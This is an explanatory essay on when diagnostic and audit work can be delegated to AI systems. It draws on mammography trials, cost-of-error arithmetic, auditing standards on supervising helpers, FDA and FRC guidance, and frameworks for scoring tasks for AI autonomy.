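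In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans to read and measures harm in points. AI alone makes 20 errors, a doctor alone makes 30, and AI with a doctor's review makes 15. Each error counts as 10 points. The doctor's time counts as 200 points for reading all the scans alone, or 150 for reviewing the AI's readings. AI alone is the best choice, with a total of 200 points. Review would prevent five errors, worth 50 points, but would add 150 points for the doctor's time.

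Now suppose a few of those errors are missed fast-growing tumours, which each carry a penalty of 200 points. AI alone misses three such tumours, and each of the other arrangements misses one. The total number of errors stays the same.

| | AI alone | Doctor alone | AI with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 17 | 29 | 14 |
| Missed fast-growing tumours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the doctor's time | 0 | 200 | 150 |
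| Total if every error costs 10 points | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Total if a missed tumour costs 200 points | 770 | 690 | 490 |

AI alone goes from the best arrangement to the worst, although it still makes fewer errors than the doctor. Review becomes the better choice once a missed tumour counts for more than 60 points, the weight of six ordinary errors. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide who should read the scans. Missed tumours determine the answer, and they are also the hardest errors to count. If the AI's true rate were only one missed tumour per 1,000 scans, about 8% of samples this size would still contain three or more by chance.

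The hospital can do better if it knows in advance where the grave errors occur. Suppose every missed tumour was in a group of 100 women who had previously had breast surgery. The hospital could let AI read the other 900 scans alone, which would produce 15 ordinary errors. A doctor would review the AI's readings of the 100 scans from the surgery group, leaving two ordinary errors and one missed tumour. The total would fall to 385 points because the doctor's time would go where it prevents the most harm.

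*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) compares the same three arrangements using X-ray readings from 159 radiologists. It counts a fixed cost whenever a radiologist takes part.

AI with a doctor's review does not always make the fewest errors, even though the doctor can ignore bad advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically when AI alone does better. A person who combined the AI's output with their own information perfectly would always improve on the AI alone. But people may treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence when both have drawn on the same scan, and so count the same information twice. If they do, AI above a certain level of ability outperforms both the person and the person with AI. AI reaches that level as soon as it surpasses the person if the two see nearly the same information, but it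 needs a clear lead if they share less.

Hill and Roadevin applied the cost comparison to breast screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They simulated 100,000 women from age 50, using accuracy figures from a Swedish trial. In the simulation, 1,545 women died from breast cancer with two radiologists, 1,535 with AI alone, 1,506 with one radiologist and AI, and 1,491 with two radiologists and AI. To compare health with money, they valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, at £20,000.

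In the model, AI alone was the best value, saving about £160 per woman, although 29 more women died of breast cancer than with one radiologist and AI. Keeping that radiologist would cost about £12.8 million more across the 100,000 women and gain about ten QALYs, or more than £1 million per QALY. The estimated health effect of AI alone was uncertain enough that it could be a loss. A health service that gave more weight to preventing cancer deaths could accept all of these estimates and still keep the radiologist.

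### Dividing a case and dividing a caseload

Delegating subtasks divides the work on a single case. An AI system might mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and leave the radiologist to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests, so a doctor is still involved in every patient's care. Dividing a caseload means letting AI handle some cases from start to finish while doctors handle the others. Similarly, an asylum office might let AI grant the strongest claims and send the rest to caseworkers.

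Dividing the caseload can save much more time than having a doctor approve every result, because that doctor still has to open every scan. But it removes the person who might have noticed a mistake. It also makes the courts' distinction between support and judgment hard to apply, since the AI both assesses the scan and decides that the patient can go home.

In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues modelled the costs of dividing breast screening between AI and radiologists. *Cost efficient mammography sharing tasks between AI and radiologists* reports that giving routine scans to AI and complex ones to radiologists was the cheapest strategy in most of their scenarios, especially where the AI was reliable and the disease moderately common.

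The simplest routing rules use the AI's stated confidence. CoDoc, for example, relies on the AI when it is confident and on the doctor otherwise. Another design lets the AI report scans it confidently classifies as normal, sends the rest to radiologists without showing them its prediction, and warns them if they overlook something it was confident about. In a retrospective study, this design improved the detection of cancers by 2.6% and the clearing of healthy women by 1.0%.

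Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue that confidence is too narrow a basis. Neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, and some results matter so much that a doctor should see them however confident the AI is. They propose sending each case to AI only, to a clinician only, or to a clinician who can see the AI's prediction. Six factors determine the route:

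- **Type of task.** Reading images and laboratory samples suits this approach better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly.
- **Clinical context.** The patient's history, symptoms and other test results may show that the AI's answer is unreliable.
- **Criticality.** A result with serious consequences needs a clinician's attention.
- **AI confidence.** The developer has to show that higher scores really do go with more accurate predictions.
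- **Known AI failures.** Cases of a kind that the AI often gets wrong should go to a clinician.
- **Known human failures.** Where clinicians often make mistakes, they should have the AI's help.

Jia and colleagues work through an example with COBIx, an AI tool that examines biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies make up about a tenth of the tissue samples laboratories receive, and 30–40% of them are normal. A pathologist would take any slide that is blurred or folded, or contains the wrong tissue. Biopsies from transplant patients would also go to a pathologist, because these patients can develop a rare disease that COBIx has not learned to recognise.

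COBIx would then classify each remaining biopsy as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. Even a small area of possible cancer would count as abnormal. A pathologist would see the AI's prediction when reviewing confident abnormal results and could ask for it when examining uncertain cases. If COBIx was confident that a biopsy was normal, the system would check the report from the endoscopy, in which a doctor had looked directly at the bowel. COBIx could issue the result alone only if the endoscopy was normal too.

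This last check protects patients in a way that a confidence score cannot, because the endoscopist's observations do not come from the slide. Disease would usually go undetected only if the endoscopist and COBIx both missed it. But Jia and colleagues only propose this workflow and do not report a trial of it. They also warn against equating the share of cases AI handles with the share of work it saves, since normal biopsies are often the quickest to read.

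They wrote that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use, but they overlooked an AI system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. No specialist checked its readings at the clinic, and it met the targets set for the FDA.

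### The MASAI trial

Breast screening is unusually well suited to testing how to divide work between doctors and AI. Programmes screen enough women to measure rare errors, and a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer. Some cancers that radiologists miss, called interval cancers, are diagnosed before the next screening because a woman notices symptoms. Many European programmes also have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can remove one reading and still keep a doctor involved.

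The largest randomised test is Sweden's MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images. The AI thus helped radiologists assess individual scans and determined how many radiologists read each one, but a radiologist still read every scan.

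According to Sánchez's summary of the results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, an increase of 29%, and did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so those with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

The final results, published in 2026 after two years of follow-up, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cases) and 1.76 with standard reading (93 cases). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reports this as 12% fewer interval cancers among the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the researchers could conclude that AI support was not worse by more than the margin they had set, but not that it was better.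 The interval cancers in the AI group were less often large or aggressive, although these comparisons were only descriptive.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, and Lund University describes most of them as small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some may never have harmed the woman, who was then treated unnecessarily. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many of the additional cancers were usefully caught early and how many were harmless.

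MASAI gives strong support for letting AI decide which scans need a second radiologist. It provides much less support for removing the first one.

### Clearing scans without a radiologist

The Spanish AITIC trial went further. It included 31,301 women who had mammograms in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, Transpara classified low-risk scans as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

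Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that an AI approach to mammography reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer found. Both increases came from standard two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional method, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

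Every scan in AITIC also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. No woman depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could compare both strategies precisely because they applied them to the same women. But the study could not show what happens when a programme withdraws the radiologists and a cancer the AI misses goes undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening.

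How many scans AI should clear depends on the cut-off score. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They scored the scans with an open-source model called Mirai and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the low-scoring ones.

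| | Cut-off of 0.05 | Cut-off of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans cleared by AI | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among the cleared scans | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers that radiologists had caught and AI would have cleared | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Radiologists had missed 19 of the 49 cancers below the lower cut-off, so the change would have added 30 missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might make up for these by reading more accurately when they have fewer scans and a larger share of them show cancer. To do so at the lower cut-off, they would have to catch nearly a quarter of the cancers they had missed among the remaining scans. Nobody knows whether they would, and the researchers' example of a 30% improvement is hypothetical.

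The higher cut-off is "mathematically optimal" in that it maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared). There were 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so maximising this sum implicitly treats one missed cancer as equal to 131 unnecessary readings. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost of an NHS reading at about £25, which would price a missed cancer at about £3,300. Few patients would agree to that figure, and the expected-harm rule at least requires someone to state openly what price they put on a missed cancer.

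*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* shows a similar trade-off. Letting AI alone handle lower-risk mammograms and one radiologist read the rest saved the most money on screening, but the health gain was 5.2 QALYs, compared with 10.8 when two radiologists read the riskier scans.

Researchers have also tested AI that clears normal chest X-rays. Across the studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, the AI cleared an average of 42.3% of X-rays and detected 97.8% of abnormal ones. In one sample of more than half a million, it cleared 54.8%. Radiologists detected 53.6% to 95.5% of abnormalities in other studies that the review cites, but those studies involved different patients and diseases, so the figures do not prove that the AI was better.

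Britain is moving more cautiously. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 screening sites that is testing whether AI can replace the second radiologist while the first stays. An earlier study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, suggests a practical reason to keep enough staff. The AI could not read 10.4% of the mammograms it received because they fell outside its permitted uses, and a computer fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it.

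### Past data, uncertain answers and patients' values

An error rate is measured on particular patients, scanners and software, and any of these can change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, the scans differed so much from the earlier test data that they had to reset its cut-off. The same system had performed well on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. In Norway, a newer version of one commercial model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A hospital that installed the update but kept its old routing rule would be using an untested combination.

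*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found that AI accuracy varied too much to assume that a result from one programme would hold in another. It supports using AI as a second reader or to sort scans, but not to replace radiologists. Its search ended in December 2025, so it did not cover AITIC or MASAI's final results.

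Supporters of allocation by performance reply that these are reasons to keep measuring. Jia and colleagues want hospitals to revisit their routing criteria whenever the AI changes, and the researchers who tested Google's system call for continuous monitoring. Supporters can add that doctors' performance also varies between hospitals, and that few patients ever learn their own doctor's error rate. Measuring works well where errors are common or show up quickly, but less well for scans that AI clears, because cancer among them is so rare. At Bernstein and colleagues' lower cut-off, a radiologist who rechecked 1,000 cleared scans would expect to find about one cancer, so the AI's miss rate could double without anyone noticing for a long time.

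Some medical questions also lack an agreed correct answer. Jia and colleagues cite research that found pathologists most prone to error when they classify certain bowel polyps and grade how abnormal the cells look. But grading depends partly on where pathologists draw the line, and someone has to choose whose grade counts as correct before anyone can count errors. Overdiagnosis is a harder problem, because once a surgeon has removed a woman's tumour, no one can find out whether it would have harmed her.

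One reply is to compare AI with the level of agreement among experts, or with patients' later outcomes, instead of with a single expert's opinion. Another is to restrict the rule to tasks where someone eventually learns the answer, as Jia and colleagues partly do by preferring image reading to intensive care. That restriction is sensible, but it limits how far the view extends beyond medicine. A caseworker who disbelieves the human rights lawyer from country B may never learn whether she was telling the truth, so an asylum office would have no reliable error rate to put into the formula.

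The costs in the formula raise a different problem, because patients value outcomes differently. Suppose a treatment gives an 80-year-old man a better chance of living another five years but leaves him too weak to live at home. He might refuse it, while another man with the same cancer might accept. No test of diagnostic accuracy can show which of them is right. The ASCO Post's *Using artificial intelligence to prescribe cancer drugs and perform other tasks* suggests that oncologists first decide which tasks to withhold from AI, such as telling patients about treatment decisions, and then ask which of the remaining tasks AI does better.

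People who favour giving each part to whoever does it better can accept this by separating forecasts from preferences. AI could estimate how long and how well the man would live under each treatment, if it does this more accurately than his doctor, and he would decide how much each outcome matters to him. His doctor has no special knowledge of his values either, though talking with her may help him work out what he wants.

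Screening makes this separation harder, because a programme has to set one cut-off for thousands of women before it knows what any of them would choose. The better option can also depend on how much the health service will pay per QALY. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI-assisted reading was better value below 30,000 Singapore dollars, while AI alone became more attractive above 35,000 to 40,000. The same study cites surveys in which people preferred AI-assisted screening to fully autonomous screening and expected healthcare providers to remain accountable. A programme could count that preference against using AI alone. It could also let women ask for a human reader, but it would then have to decide how many radiologists to keep for them.

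## The view that work can be delegated if it can be checked: auditing

Giving each part of a decision to the person or AI that does it better works only if someone eventually learns the right answer, and auditors often don't. An external auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. A fraud the auditor misses may stay hidden for years or forever, so an audit firm can't simply count its mistakes to decide who should do which work.

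The partner who signs the opinion on a large retailer's accounts cannot do all the work in person, because the accounts rest on millions of transactions. The profession therefore had to decide long before AI what a partner may delegate. Its answer is largely that a partner may delegate any kind of task if someone responsible can supervise the work and verify the result at a reasonable cost.

Under this approach, auditors don't need to sort every task into support or judgment. An assistant could calculate depreciation or assess whether a customer will pay its debts, provided that it shows its data and reasoning in a form the auditor can test. The approach also explains why a court might accept a list of linked cases from a search tool but refuse a memo analysing them, since the list is much quicker to check. It requires less data than the medical approach, because a hospital has to know how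 often an AI system misses cancer before letting it clear scans alone, whereas an auditor can check a particular answer against the invoice. Testing the work also enables a partner to explain it to an inspector, which just signing it does not.

### The rules for human helpers

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 220 requires the partner in charge of an audit to direct, supervise and review the team's work. Direction means explaining what a task is for and where the risks are. Supervision means following the work and dealing with problems, and review means examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A junior can therefore draft an assessment of a difficult accounting estimate if more senior people test it.

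Specialists' work is harder to check because the auditor may be unable to do it. For example, an actuary may value a company's pension obligations, or a geologist may estimate how much ore is left in its mine. ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, then assess the findings and any important assumptions, methods and source data. An auditor who could not build the actuary's model can still check whether its life expectancies fit the company's records of its pensioners. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

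The strictest rules concern internal auditors, who work for the company and test its controls. They appear in the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), from the board that sets international auditing standards. The external auditor may rely on work that the internal audit department has already done, or may ask internal auditors to carry out audit procedures under supervision, which the standard calls "direct assistance". Either way, the external auditor has to make all the significant judgments. These include:

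- assessing the risks of material misstatement;
- deciding whether the team has done enough testing;
- evaluating management's assumption that the company can stay in business;
- evaluating significant accounting estimates;
- judging whether the accounts disclose enough.

Internal auditors may observe stock counts or trace transactions through the accounting system. They may not give direct assistance in a higher-risk area if the work needs more than limited judgment, or on matters they have already handled and reported to management. The external auditor must check some of their direct assistance against the underlying evidence, and must repeat some of the internal audit department's finished work when relying on it.

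The British, Irish and Australian versions of the standard go further and prohibit direct assistance altogether. They are published by the audit regulators in the UK (the Financial Reporting Council, or FRC) and Ireland (IAASA, 2022), and by Australia's standard-setter (the AUASB).

A firm's own junior may draft the same assessments that an internal auditor may not make, so these bans do not show that judgment is impossible to delegate. The internal auditor is treated differently because they are employed by the company being audited and so are not independent. Under ISA 610, competence and safeguards on objectivity cannot make up for each other. An auditor who delegates work must therefore consider whether the helper has a reason to get the result wrong, as well as whether someone can check it.

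### An AI assistant under the same rules

An AI assistant resembles each of these helpers in some ways. Like a junior, it follows instructions, and like an actuary, it may use methods the auditor cannot reproduce. Some of ISA 610's conditions apply to it better than others.

| Condition for internal auditors | Closest equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| "Adequate technical training and proficiency in auditing" | Good results in tests of the specific task |
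| Freedom from "bias, conflict of interest or undue influence of others" | Checks on the supplier's interests and on prompts that invite a particular answer |
| "A systematic and disciplined approach" | Fixed prompts, controlled versions and a record of each step |
| No direct assistance on matters they have already handled | A different model or method from the one the company used to prepare its accounts |
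| "Reperformance of some of the work" | A person or an independent method repeats some of it |
| An external auditor who is still "sufficiently involved in the audit" | A limit on the total amount of work the AI does |

Software can probably meet the condition on method more easily than people can, since an AI tool can apply the same written instructions to every contract. Its competence is harder to establish. A professional qualification is some evidence of how a person will handle related work, but a model that reliably finds payment terms may still misjudge when a company should record the revenue.

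Using an AI assistant can compromise an auditor's independence, even though the assistant owns no shares in the company and cannot be intimidated by its finance director. The assistant's supplier could be one of the firm's audit clients, and the auditor may word a prompt so that it invites a reassuring answer. A newer problem arises if the company used a model to decide how to account for a contract and the auditor then asks the same model whether the treatment is right. The model may repeat its mistake, and the auditor could take this for independent confirmation. Running the tool a second time is also a poor substitute for repeating the work, because the tool may make the same mistake again.

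The last condition, ISA 610's requirement that the external auditor consider the total amount of delegated work, may matter most. An internal audit department's limited staff restricts how much work it can take over. An AI assistant could contribute to nearly every part of an audit, and each use might look reasonable by itself.

### The arithmetic of checking

Delegation saves time only if

time to prepare + time to check < time to do the work

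Preparing includes writing instructions and testing the tool, and checking includes correcting its mistakes. If the assistant's error rate is e and checking catches a share d of the errors, the rate of errors that remain is

e(1 − d)

If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and checking catches 80% of its errors, errors remain in 2% of cases. An assistant that is wrong only 4% of the time leaves the same error rate if its users check less carefully and catch only half.

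In a hypothetical example, an audit team has to find the refund clauses in a software company's 400 sales contracts, because a right to a refund can mean that the company has recorded revenue too early. Reading each contract takes 15 minutes, so the task takes 100 hours by hand, and the team gets eight contracts wrong. An AI assistant takes ten hours to set up and test. It gets 20 contracts (5%) wrong, reporting a refund clause that isn't there in ten and missing a real one in the other ten.

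The team can check the AI in two ways. Reading only the clause the AI cites, or the few passages it relied on, takes three minutes per contract and catches nine of the ten false reports but none of the missed clauses. Rereading the whole contract takes 12 minutes and catches nine of every ten errors of either kind. The team could also reread the 100 riskiest contracts in full and read only those clauses or passages in the rest. The table assumes that half the errors of each kind are in those 100 contracts.

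| | Hours | Contracts still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team does the work by hand | 100 | 8 |
| AI, team opens citations | 30 | 11 |
| AI, team rereads everything | 90 | 2 |
| AI, team rereads the 100 riskiest and opens citations for the rest | 45 | 6.5 on average |

Opening citations saves 70 hours, but it catches only 45% of the errors and leaves more errors than the team would have made by hand. Rereading everything greatly improves accuracy but saves 10 hours. The mixed approach is faster and more accurate than working by hand, but only because the team knew which contracts were more likely to contain errors. If the errors were spread evenly across all 400 contracts, about 8.75 would remain, slightly more than by hand.

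Most of the difficulty in checking comes from missed clauses. If an assistant wrongly says that a clause grants a refund, the checker can catch the error by reading the cited clause. To find a clause the assistant missed, the checker has to search the source, and a thorough search can take nearly as long as the original task.

Auditors test whether recorded sales happened by picking entries in the ledger and looking for the matching delivery notes. However carefully they do this, it can't reveal a sale that was never recorded, so to test whether the ledger is complete they have to start from the delivery notes and look for the entries. Opening an AI assistant's citations is like the first test, because it can show whether the sources support what the assistant wrote but not whether the assistant left something out.

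An auditor can run the second kind of test on a sample. But rereading a random 40 of the 400 contracts would take the team eight hours and still leave about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten that contain missed clauses. The team could also plant contracts with known refund clauses to see whether the AI finds them, or tell it to report anything doubtful. Reporting doubtful clauses turns some omissions into false alarms, which are quicker to check.

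The formula also assumes that checkers never reject a correct answer. In *Man Versus Machine*, a 2022 experiment, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate, either from their firm's AI system or from a human specialist. Auditors who received it from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the accounts, particularly when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Auditors may react differently now that chatbots are widely used, but the result suggests that an audit could lose the benefit of a correct AI output because the person in charge discounts it. The value of d is also uncertain, since automation bias can make people miss errors they have the time and skill to find.

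### What British regulators accept

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the regulator's guidance on generative and agentic AI as the first from any audit regulator. Agentic systems pursue a goal through several steps with some independence. The guidance, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), lists five kinds of faulty output: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It then works through two examples from a hypothetical firm and reaches opposite conclusions about how much a person has to check.

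In one, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. It divides the minutes into numbered passages that it can cite, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter when in doubt. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. By the arithmetic above, the firm can't expect to save much time, but it expects a better audit because the summary may direct the auditor to the most relevant passages or reveal a pattern that a tired reader would miss.

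The firm considers whether a more complex system could produce summaries good enough for the auditor to skip the minutes. It decides that this might be possible in theory, but that it is too uncertain whether current models could do it consistently. The requirement to read the minutes therefore depends on how well the tools perform, and a firm with stronger evidence of their reliability could decide differently.

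In the other example, an AI tool reads all of a company's sales contracts and selects the ones that auditors should test. It looks for simple warning signs, such as refunds, bonuses and long terms. It also assesses technical matters, such as whether the company has promised the customer several separate things or when control of the goods passes. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and auditors test every contract above a threshold. The tool can refer uncertain cases to a person, but nobody reviews its classification of each contract. The auditors consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company and watch for signs that the tool has misjudged the risks.

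The firm can justify this because auditors have long tested only a sample of contracts. The AI changes how the firm picks the sample, and auditors may also test the same revenue in other ways. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the tool still reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. For example, having a tool read every contract with some errors may reduce that risk more than having a person read 30 contracts carefully.

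In this example, AI does work that courts would probably call judgment, including assessing what a contract means for the accounts. But this relies on a looser kind of checking, because a person may never see a dangerous contract if the tool gives it a low score. The firm is relying on tests it ran before deployment, so it needs to know the tool's error rate on similar contracts, just as a hospital needs to know the error rate on similar scans. As in the hospital, that rate is hard to estimate, because serious misstatements are rare and next year's contracts may differ from the ones tested.

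Agentic systems make it harder to choose what to check. The FRC notes that a small error at one step can grow as later steps build on it, and that a system can drift from its original goal as it compresses earlier instructions to save space. It recommends control points where a person reviews intermediate results or authorises the next action. An auditor who sees only the final report might find each statement well supported without noticing that the system had stopped looking for what the auditor wanted.

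The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how auditors can sometimes find what an AI tool has overlooked. The tool picks out unusual journals, which are entries in a company's ledger, to help auditors look for fraud. It flags some because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they become suspicious of the unflagged journals with the same description. They discover that the company had described those journals wrongly, although the transactions were genuine.

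The auditors found the problem because the firm required them to understand why the tool had flagged each journal entry as unusual. Explanations can therefore help people detect omissions as well as false statements, if something odd in the reported items points to the missing ones. An AI assistant that omitted one paragraph of a witness statement without saying so might leave no such clue.

The same publication suggests that auditors may need to document less about a research tool if they check all its outputs against the cited sources. If a person has independently confirmed each statement, AI's role in finding it matters less.

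### What audit firms had checked

Britain's largest audit firms were better at testing automated tools before use than at learning what happened afterwards. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the regulator, the FRC, examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve these tools for use in audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable outputs. Only two firms' approval templates explicitly recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use, although other firms put these in training material or guidance.

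None of the firms formally measured whether the tools improved audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, often because they needed the numbers to manage software licences. Most reapproved a tool only after a change or update, and one set a maximum of three years between approvals. The firms supplied this information in 2024, when their generative AI tools were limited to uses such as chatbots, so their practices have probably changed since. But a firm that wants to reduce human review because a tool performed well in testing needs to know whether the tool still performs well in real audits.

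### The American rules

The US has updated its auditing rules for data analysis but has no comparable standard for generative AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, adopted amendments on "technology-assisted analysis" in June 2024. These cover the use of software, with or without AI, to analyse electronic information. The PCAOB says they should make auditors who use such tools less likely to issue an opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the first full audits under them will finish in 2027.

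The amendments put more emphasis on controls over information technology and on using data that is detailed enough for the purpose, according to the Federal Register. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Erica Williams, then the board's chair, warned, for example, that auditors might fail to investigate items the software had identified, or might not properly evaluate electronic information that came from a third party through the company before relying on it. She also worried that some auditors would avoid the technology, even where it would produce better evidence, because they doubted that the old standards allowed it.

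Her first example concerns items the software has already found. It does not help with misstatements the software missed, which are the harder problem for a reviewer.

In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said that firms needed clear guidance on testing AI models, documenting their use and controlling quality (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the PCAOB planned research on whether it should respond to auditors' and companies' growing use of technology. Jim Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, thinks that AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026). For now, American auditors mostly have to apply standards written for other technology and for human helpers.

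### The same test in medical device law

In American law, whether medical software needs the FDA's oversight also depends partly on whether professionals can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a program that reads mammograms remains a device even if professionals can review the basis for its findings.

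Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because of a patient's kidney test, and shows the test result and the relevant guideline. A doctor can check both and disagree. In its January 2026 revision of the guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommends that makers explain the software's logic, the data behind it and how they validated it, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. Such flags would catch some omissions, but not a missing fact that the software isn't set up to check for. The FDA also recognises that in an emergency, doctors may have no time to review the basis for the advice.

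The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools depends instead on whether the system materially influences the decision. Advice can influence a doctor greatly and still be easy to check, so the American test might exempt software that the European one would not, if the rest of the law treated the two products alike. But the American test concerns what doctors are able to review, so a program can pass even if busy doctors seldom look at the reasons it gives.

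### Scoring tasks for delegation

General frameworks try to turn these considerations into rules for any profession. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, scores each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that specific task before. The scores determine one of four levels of autonomy:

- The AI supports a person who does the work.
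- The AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before use.
- The AI produces the output and people check a sample, starting at 20%.
- The AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits.

Some tasks are closed to AI altogether. One would be deciding whether the human rights lawyer from country B is lying in her asylum claim, because the result is hard to verify and an error could be fatal. A tool with a good record might be allowed to find country reports, subject to full review.

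The AI moves up a level only after several rounds of good results, and moves down immediately after a critical error. For the second level, Bara suggests setting aside 30% to 60% of the planned effort for checking. Every output needs a named human owner, even if that person does not review it personally.

Tomašev and colleagues describe more characteristics of a task, including its cost, duration and uncertainty, but do not combine them into a score. They treat reversibility separately, whereas Bara considers it only as part of how serious an error would be. Separating the two is useful because a serious error can be easy to undo if someone finds it before the decision takes effect. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that monitoring an AI closely on a critical task may cost so much that a human assistant is cheaper. Here too, the comparison has to include the cost of preparing and checking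 the work.

Bara's rules and the FRC's contract example conflict. Bara's rules require full human review of any task with serious legal or financial consequences, however good the AI's record. The FRC's hypothetical firm lets its tool sort contracts without a person reviewing each one. Whether a task needs full review depends partly on whether the consequences are counted for the whole audit or for each contract. A wrong audit opinion can cost investors a great deal, but one wrongly ranked contract may do little harm if other tests would catch the misstatement. Anyone who divides a decision finely enough could make almost every piece look minor, so ISA 610's question about the auditor's total involvement would be a useful addition to both frameworks.

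Neither framework provides strong evidence about which work can be delegated. Tomašev and colleagues draw on research about organisations and automation, which supports their choice of factors. Bara uses some of the same research, along with ideas from industrial quality control, and demonstrates the scheme on an invented software team. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates and leaves field tests to future work. No experiment yet shows that 20% is a better starting sample than 10%, or that teams using the scheme make fewer mistakes than teams using common sense.

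Bara also raises a problem that the checking formula leaves out. Firms adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but they need those people to check its work, and people who stop doing a task gradually get worse at it. Bara recommends that teams regularly do some delegated work without AI. The FRC's 2026 guidance mentions the gradual loss of human expertise as a risk to firms but covers only risks on individual audits. If an audit firm's juniors stopped reading contracts, the firm would save their time now, but in ten years it might have few partners who could tell when the AI had missed a clause.

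## The view that preparing a decision already shapes it: intelligence analysis

To check an assistant's work, an auditor must form a view of the evidence independently of the assistant. Some intelligence professionals and at least one American judge doubt that this is possible once someone else has prepared the material. They argue that whoever selects, frames and condenses the material has already made part of the judgment, so there is no clear boundary between supporting a decision and making it.

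Intelligence agencies have long experience of this problem because their job is to prepare other people's decisions. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says that decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making to intelligence agencies. A president cannot sit in on another government's discussions, so an agency recruits someone who can and then works out what that person's reports mean.

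### How an analyst reaches a judgment

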